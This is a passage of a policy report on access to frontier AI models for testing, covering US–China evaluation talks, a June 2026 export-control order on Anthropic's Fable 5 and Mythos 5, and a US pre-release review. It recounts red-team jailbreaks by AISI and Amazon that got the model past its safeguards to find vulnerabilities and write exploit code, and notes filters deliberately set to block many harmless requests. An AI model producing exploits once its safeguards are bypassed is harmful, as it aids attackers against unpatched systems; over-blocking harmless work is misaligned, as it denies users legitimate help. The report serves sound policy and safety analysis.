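The 1972 convention banning biological weapons, by contrast, has no inspection system. Negotiators spent about six years drafting a protocol that would have required declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making cheating much easier to detect. American drug companies had worried that visitors would learn their production methods.

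The two cases differ partly because of what an inspector has to measure. An inspector can test whether a sample contains a banned chemical, and the answer reveals little about the rest of the factory. But a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same microbes and tanks, so an inspector has to see much more to tell them apart, and may still not be sure.

AI testing includes both kinds of problem. Counting how many of 100 hacking tasks a model can solve reveals almost nothing about how the developer built it. Finding out whether the model hides its aims may require access to activations and training records, and the result may still be uncertain. Unlike a chemical inspector, who cannot make nerve gas with a test result, an evaluator who tests Mythos on real software may come away with a working attack.

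Some Chinese experts have an objection similar to the American one. Geopolitechs reports that they worry foreigners would use joint evaluations to gather intelligence on Chinese AI companies and on industrial or government data. They would probably consider white-box inspection unacceptable, but others point out that promises based only on black-box tests are hard to verify. If an American institute had asked a Chinese company for the internals of its best unreleased model, Beijing might well have reacted as Washington did. The chemical treaty eases this problem by imposing the same inspections on everyone. The representative in Singapore is not reported to have offered Anthropic access to a Chinese model in return.

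### Telling an evaluation from an acquisition

Managed access works by controlling what the requester asks for, who runs the machines, what leaves the room and who sees the results. The same details can help distinguish a request to test a model from an attempt to acquire it.

An evaluator should be able to name a question about the model and ask only for the access needed to answer it. Someone who wants to use the model for any purpose, for as long as they like, is asking for a customer's access. If the developer or a neutral body runs the machines, it can end the test at any time and check the output. That output should also suit the purpose of the evaluation. Scores on invented networks are of little use to an attacker, but a list of flaws in real software would help one break in. The results should reach somebody who can reduce the risk, usually including the developer. This is the least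 reliable of the signs, because governments can have good reasons to keep a test result secret.

| | Typical of evaluation | Typical of acquisition | The Singapore request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the requester asks for | A named test with an end date | Open-ended use, or a copy | Access, with no test reported |
| Who runs the machines | The developer or a neutral body | The requester | Probably Anthropic or its suppliers, as for approved partners |
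| What leaves the room | Scores and agreed extracts | Weights, working attacks or answers in bulk | Probably every answer the model gave |
| Who sees the results | The developer and others who can act on them | The requester alone | Unknown |

The request looks like an attempt to acquire the use of Mythos Preview, though little about it is public. That alone does not make it sinister, since an approved American bank also acquires the use of the model and keeps every answer. The four questions can show that the representative was not asking to do an evaluation, but not whether China would have used the model for defence or attack. Anthropic had to decide that based on how far it trusted the user, and its ownership rule already excluded every Chinese-controlled organisation.

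A Chinese institute that mainly wanted to know how dangerous Mythos Preview was could have made a much better request by designing 100 hacking challenges on invented networks and asking Anthropic to run them on isolated machines, perhaps in Singapore, with a neutral observer present. Only the number of challenges solved and the time each took would have left the building, and both governments would have received these results. Beijing would have learned how urgently its companies needed to repair their systems. It would still have had to trust that Anthropic had supplied the real model, although the observer could have compared the model's digital fingerprint with that of the version Anthropic's partners used. Anthropic would have had to persuade Washington that the results were safe to share. Anthropic's existing rule would not have allowed any of this, but an official could have recognised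 the request as a test.

This arrangement would not repair any Chinese systems. To do that, Anthropic could run Mythos on widely used open-source software and report the flaws to the people who maintain it, including those in China. American export rules exempt this kind of disclosure from the controls on hacking technology. But since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, so the state might learn of a flaw before anyone had fixed it. To protect its private software, a Chinese bank would have to send the code to an American company that works with the US government. It would probably refuse, for much the same reason that Anthropic refused in Singapore.

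### What later talks did about testing

Before the Singapore request, the two governments had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and it went badly. Singer writes that the American side brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. A few months later, the United States convened a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

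Singer saw better prospects in 2026, partly because Shanghai AI Lab had begun running its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder considered similar to Anthropic's. Singer opposed easing US chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. According to Geopolitechs, American experts in unofficial talks had proposed working together on testing, standards and red-teaming without sharing core models or sensitive technical details.

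Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to hold government talks on AI, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) from CCTV News, China's state broadcaster. At their next summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The White House called the November meeting the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a name Berkowitz (2026) also reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

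Huxiu connects the incident channel to a near miss earlier in the year. An American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. US forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst noticed the report was baseless. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, two days before negotiators met in New York, but neither government has said it led to the agreement. The channel is for warnings after something has gone wrong, so it does not give either country a way to test the other's models. Huxiu reported in late September that the two sides had not settled who would decide what counts as a serious threat. The US trade representative had also kept chip controls off the agenda.

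In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By the four questions above, this exchange would be easy to allow because neither side would get access to the other's models. But without that access, neither side could use the exchange to check whether the other's models were as safe as their developers claimed.

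Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to the Chinese state news agency's account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for humans to stay in control. Neither account includes joint testing or an exchange of test methods. Five days after the summit, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri was still proposing that the two governments next discuss developers' duties before release.

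## The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In April, Anthropic chose to refuse a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos Preview. In June, the US Commerce Department took over such decisions by ordering Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners working for AISI as well as those working for Chinese military intelligence.

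### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets approved organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

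On launch day, Xander Davies, the head of AISI's red team, wrote that within a few hours of getting access, his colleagues had a jailbreak that could make the model give harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a task in which the model used software tools (Davies, quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and Davies had claimed only progress towards one.

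The report that alarmed the US government came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Accounts of the next few days conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and approved its deployment (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Both could be right if officials changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

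Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on Friday 12 June, telling it to apply for an "individually-validated license", which the government grants case by case, before any export or transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination or foreign person. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

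Lutnick may have wanted the model withdrawn for everyone. According to a reporter's post reproduced on Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the company could not make the model available under these terms, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary on the order, also argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too and used export controls to do it. If so, foreign safety testers lost access as a side effect of a general recall.

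### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides then talked almost daily. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order and adopt a new process for assessing AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

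On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had been using Mythos models through Glasswing earlier that month. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

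Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the withdrawal was based on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

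Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless coding requests than before. It promised designated US government partners earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for government tests. It offered no comparable access to foreign institutes or private evaluators, but it opened a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

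### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used its power over emerging technologies.

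The department first had to treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as technology. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time it had done so with a model itself, rather than its weights or source code. The legal definition depends on what the technology is needed for, and Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which these models were needed. Mythos 5 can help write hacking software, but people and other models write it too, so it is hard to argue that Mythos 5 is needed for that. The regulations list "models" among the forms technology can take, but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before large language models existed.

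The department also had to treat remote use as a "release" of the model, contrary to the three BIS opinions, which were still on the agency's website. In a release, a foreign engineer usually reads source code or a design and learns how the technology works. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 learns almost nothing about how Anthropic built the model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the department's interpretation as stretching the law to cover "mere usage".

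Mayer Brown considers a narrower reading possible, in which BIS was worried about the attacks the model could help produce and did not mean to claim power over AI models in general. This reading would better explain the order's purpose, but the order still required a licence for harmless uses, such as a Canadian asking Fable 5 to proofread a letter.

Another problem was that the licence requirement covered the whole world, while section 744.22(b) concerns users tied to particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to the fear of foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground. The government could fairly argue that anonymous customers in any foreign country are a risk, because a Chinese agent can open an account in Canada. That argument hardly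 applies to British officials whom Anthropic had already chosen as testers.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, using a temporary classification called 0Y521. Developers could then work out for themselves whether a model was covered.

### Kessler's testimony and the Legion lawsuit

Two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, in a letter that the Office of Representative Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the law requires before it can name an emerging technology. They also asked who had evaluated the models, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted.

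Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of this at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. This explanation fits section 744.22(b), under which BIS sends such letters. It does not clearly answer the four members' question, which was about the separate power over emerging technologies.

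Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, and he named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that does such work.

A court might have settled whether Lutnick had the powers he claimed. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its platform, and that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act.

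Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on the question, so BIS could try the same argument again. Kessler told the committee that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

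### Which testers would have needed a licence

Anthropic, not the tester, had to apply because it was the exporter. The table shows how the three letters applied to teams that wanted to test the models through an API.

| Team | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-American team in the United States | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| San Francisco team with one British member on a work visa | Licence for the British member | For Mythos 5, no licence if the employer was on the annex; for Fable 5, still a licence | No licence |
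| AISI in London | Licence | Licence, since the annex reportedly covered US institutions | No licence |

"All-American" includes permanent residents. When rumours spread that the researcher Andrej Karpathy could not use his own company's models, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* pointed out that Karpathy has a green card and so counted as a US person. American citizenship would probably not have helped someone working at AISI in London, because the licence requirement also covered exports to any other country.

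The San Francisco team could have taken its British member off the test, but separating the work might have been difficult. Greenberg Traurig warns that a foreign employee can reach a controlled model indirectly, through software that sends it requests automatically. If the team had used Fable 5 to grade another model's answers, for example, the British member could have needed a licence to test that other model.

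The unenforced 2025 rule would have let the same person, as a permanent employee, work with a full copy of a controlled model, whereas the June order required a licence for even a single prompt. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House, said the Biden administration had generally exempted foreign staff in the United States from controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on business.

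### What happened to evaluators and foreign staff

In practice, the all-American team also lost access on 12 June, because Anthropic had switched off the models for every customer. Between 26 and 30 June, the team could get Mythos 5 back only if its organisation was on the government's list. Anthropic described the listed organisations as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and news reports do not mention any private evaluators among them.

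Some testing continued during the shutdown. By 30 June, CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic created the new filter during the shutdown, so CAISI must have had access to it while the public did not. Anthropic also wrote on 30 June that "expert safety researchers", whom it did not name, were still trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

Neither Anthropic's account nor the news reports establish whether AISI kept or lost its access, or whether Anthropic applied for a licence on its behalf. If AISI lost access, Anthropic had to rebuild its safeguards without a team that had just spent several days making progress against them. RUSI argues that evaluators will need more access as models improve, partly to help developers find jailbreaks.

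The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and nearly a week later many workers still did not know why the government had issued it, according to a New York Times report relayed in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. Reports do not cover safety staff separately, so it is hard to know how much safety work stopped.

The partial exemption of 26 June let those staff, such as a British researcher at Anthropic, use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 still required a licence. Read literally, the letter let them work with the version that had fewer safeguards but not test the public version's safeguards, which were the reason for the dispute.

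It is also unclear who kept access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which implies that partners abroad could keep using the older model. But Lutnick's phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" could easily include Mythos Preview. Continued access mattered to defenders overseas and to AISI, which had tested Mythos Preview in the spring and could have kept testing it if it still had access.

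### The bypass as the reason for the order

Both sides agree that the jailbreak played a part. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on 13 June that the government had told Anthropic about it, and that Amodei had called it a minor risk and refused to fix it. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that Sacks said the administration had then acted reluctantly. Baran reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns about possible jailbreaks.

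Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later tested other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, a foreign spy could have gotten the same help from other models without this bypass.

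A bypass could still matter if it revealed a wider weakness in the safeguards. Anthropic replies that it had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that the technique got only requests of this kind through. The industry had no agreed scale against which officials could check that claim. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how far its results go beyond those of existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the method. By Anthropic's own account of the tests, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure.

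Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and the government has not published the evidence outsiders would need to judge it. The best independent check so far supports Anthropic. CAISI, the body whose assessments Kessler cited, agreed that both the original and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", according to a summary of its view that Anthropic published after the dispute was over.

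### Suspected Chinese access and the quarrel with Anthropic

The claim about Chinese access comes from Albergotti's Semafor article of 13 June, in which a person familiar with the matter said officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The article did not identify the group or explain how it gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the export controls. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) later gave the suspicion as the reason for the order, but offered no further evidence.

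Anthropic's denial covers only what officials told the company, and officials may have withheld intelligence. Lutnick's reference to military intelligence in China and Russia fits the suspicion, but he had to cite such a risk to use section 744.22(b). Semafor also reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Such a partner could be a security risk even if no Chinese group had used the model.

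Some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to rule out using its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Between 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

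A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were illegal and baseless, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's written justification for them "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ruling does not cover Lutnick's order, but it makes it more plausible that officials would use national-security powers against Anthropic for weak reasons.

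Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Commerce also lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be short for a punishment. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request too, but Anthropic received an order with threats of prosecution. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

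The bypass is the best-documented trigger, while the claim of Chinese access comes from a single unnamed person. The quarrel between the government and the company may help explain why a disagreement over one bug report led to a worldwide ban within days. McGuire mentioned "deep personal animosity" between the two and thought the same thing might never happen to OpenAI or Google.

### Whether the order was justified

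The government can build much of its case from Anthropic's own statements. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind filters, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal way round them. AISI had made substantial progress towards one in a few days. If a hostile state found one first, it could attack American systems that nobody had yet repaired. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. A successful attack on a power grid could do lasting damage, while customers who lost Fable 5 could use another model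 in the meantime.

This is a good argument for a short pause while someone checks the safeguards, but a weaker explanation of what the government did. According to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* from Fox Business, Lutnick's public reasons for lifting the controls were Anthropic's commitments and a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not say that the government had finished repairing its systems.

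The critics' best argument is that export controls were the wrong tool. A licence requirement based on nationality would have left an American criminal free to use Fable 5, while a British official needed permission to test it. If Lutnick wanted to stop everyone from using it, he used a law about foreign transfers to carry out a domestic recall. Transformer accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that this decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold. In an August letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators complained that the security concern was undisclosed and that negotiations were held out of public view. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

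McGuire had more sympathy for the officials, since such models are hard to regulate and the risks are real, but he called their approach ad hoc and chaotic. He complained that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips used to make them reach China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order might lead Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies and return to China.

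The order also showed allies that Washington could cut off their access overnight. RUSI notes that a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, announced plans that month for a "fully sovereign" British model. Such a model might protect British businesses from another shutdown, but it would not help AISI test American models.

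## The US government's review of models before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5, President Trump signed an order meant to let the government examine powerful models early, with their developers' agreement. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with the security risks of advanced AI.

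### Executive Order 14409

The order, dated 2 June 2026, was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review.

They had to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of how well a model can hack, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies.

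The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. These partners get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might use covered models this way.

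A draft from May would have given the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The maximum is 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, which is just over the 20 that Charnock and colleagues want for even the shallowest level of evaluator access.

The order does not specify whether officials can only send prompts to the model during that time, or can also switch off its safeguards and inspect its internals. It does call for protections against leaks, insider threats and misuse of the developer's intellectual property. The benchmark covers only hacking, so deceiving its users or being able to help someone make a pathogen would not make a model a covered model.

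The order's section on the review ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that never asks for a review therefore breaks no rule in the order. But the disclaimer applies only to that section and does not affect the government's powers under other laws, including the export-control law that Commerce invoked against Anthropic on 12 June.

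### The unpublished framework

The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August, the order's deadline, but it has not published the text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the framework covers certain models whose code the developer does not release, and that officials have described it only in general terms, without naming the participating companies or giving a legal basis. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four government bodies for them on 1 September. Members of Congress were already attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

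It is unknown whether the framework limits sharing models with foreign governments. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unanswered, along with which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it.

The order itself does not ban foreign testing, but its timetable could delay it. If giving a model to AISI counts as releasing it to a trusted partner, AISI would have to wait until the US government's 30 days were over. If it counts as part of the developer's own testing, AISI could start at once. For a time, the US government reportedly asked developers to keep unreleased models from AISI, and only the framework's text could show whether the framework contained the same restriction.

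### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 while officials were still writing the framework. It had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. This account comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, the think tank that published it.

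Accounts differ slightly on who chose the early users. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, while *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the risk-analysis firm Stratfor, describes them as vetted by the government. Vetting would mean that officials had to approve every user, rather than only being able to object.

The delay lasted only 12 days, but the request went further than the executive order. The order provides for early government access and a joint choice of trusted partners. It has no procedure for asking a developer to postpone a public release or for approving one afterwards. Neither OpenAI nor Altman said in these statements which ability had worried officials or what changed between 26 June and 8 July.

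GPT-5.6 may be the publicly known case of a wider practice. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain what rejection involved, so it is unclear whether the government blocked their release or asked for better safeguards.

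### What CAISI, private evaluators and the public can learn

The order does not mention CAISI. Commerce's only role is to be consulted, through the head of the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, and BGR notes that the May draft did not include Commerce in the consultation. CAISI still tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, and AI companies later reported their progress in code-breaking mathematics to both CAISI and the NSA. CAISI's work on Fable 5 suggests that VandeHei goes too far in calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models in tests. However, the NSA's director has the final say on which models are covered.

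Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have no defined role. Officials may share the government's assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which could include evaluators, but they do not have to. Trusted-partner status does not suit evaluators well either, because its stated purpose is to protect infrastructure.

A developer can still invite METR to test a covered model under a separate agreement, but the government's review may leave little time for this before launch. If a company plans to launch six weeks after it finishes a model and the government takes the first 30 days, an evaluator that has to wait for the government to finish gets at most 12 days, unless the company delays the launch. An evaluator that works at the same time as the government loses no time, and the order does not prohibit this.

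| Part of the review | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | It measures hacking ability | The tasks and the threshold |
| Designation | The NSA's director decides | A list of the models that qualify |
| Framework | It was complete on 1 August | The text, the companies taking part and the legal basis |
| Trusted partners | Developers and officials choose them together | The criteria |
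| Results | What a developer or an unnamed official chooses to reveal | The scores, and the reasons for delaying or clearing a model |

The situation described in the last row means that published results will probably look better than the full set. Anthropic published CAISI's praise of its safeguards, as any company would, but a company whose safeguards did badly would have little reason to publish that.

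### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Supporters of the review base their case on what the models can do. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns that they can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with minimal human input. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to protect government networks and infrastructure while keeping America's lead. If a model can break into a hospital's network, officials need to know before it goes on sale, and Congress is unlikely to pass a law in the weeks between training and launch.

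The tasks, and perhaps the exact threshold, have to be secret. Developers who knew the tasks could train for them, and foreign intelligence services would be interested in a list of the ones that worry the NSA most. The government could still publish how long a review may last, who can be a trusted partner and how a developer can contest a decision.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built a licensing system without a law authorizing it. The government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets early access and influences when the model is released to the public. The think tank says these steps together work like a licence, although none of them is one on its own. Developers comply because they saw Commerce take Fable 5 off the market. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after that order.

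The think tank is mostly worried about abuse. An administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release, or approve one company's model and delay a competitor's. It could also make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's. These examples are hypothetical. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

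"Licensing" is a fair description of GPT-5.6's release, because the company waited for permission, but it is less clearly right for the system as a whole. A licensing law would normally punish a company for releasing a model without approval. Nobody outside knows whether the framework includes such a penalty, and no developer is publicly known to have simply refused. The government's power comes from the fear that it would use export controls again, which is reasonable because Commerce kept the right to reimpose them on Anthropic. VandeHei's report that several models were rejected would considerably strengthen the think tank's case if confirmed.

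### Access as a security matter

Louise Marie Hurel, lead author of the taskforce report on the risks of evaluator access, makes a different criticism in RUSI's commentary on the June order. She draws on the security studies idea of securitisation, in which officials present an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures, and a small group then decides it away from ordinary debate and disclosure. Hurel accepts that the most advanced AI deserves some of this attention, but she objects that "a narrow few" increasingly decide who may use these models, when and on what terms, and that outsiders cannot see the terms.

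In line with her description, Trump has since chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force". Staged releases existed long before Executive Order 14409. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps in 2019 and publicly explained why. The order added a stage reserved for the government, with a classified threshold for entering it.

Hurel also explains why a voluntary system can be hard to refuse even without threats. A company that shares its models stays close to a large customer, and official status as a trusted partner may be worth money. Each company bargains alone because the industry has no common standard for access. A company the Pentagon has just declared a supply-chain risk is in an especially weak position. Hurel thinks a shared standard would give companies something to cite when an official asks for more access. It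 would also help evaluators, who now have to negotiate what "appropriate" access means with each developer.

She also has doubts about what a pre-release review can find. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model and software the group had built around it. Testing a model alone may not show what skilled people can do with it once they add such software.

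### Proposals for outside checks

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on a flaw in the order's design. The NSA's director helps write the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark contained a faulty task that made every model look harmless, the people best placed to notice would be the ones who had approved it.

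The proposal would bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run bodies that work mainly for the government. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute are two candidates. They already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the Pentagon. They take no money from AI developers, because their agreements restrict outside work. The centres would assess the evaluation standards, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that this would take extra time and money.

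This would be an improvement, and officials could adopt it without declassifying anything. However, the centres depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would check, than of the developers. METR and Apollo Research would still be outside the review.

The federation's other proposal would help private evaluators more. The federation wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. If the listed functions included safety testing of models, a private evaluator could apply for early access and challenge a refusal. The federation mainly has infrastructure companies in mind, so somebody would have to argue for adding evaluators.

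### The dispute over cryptography research

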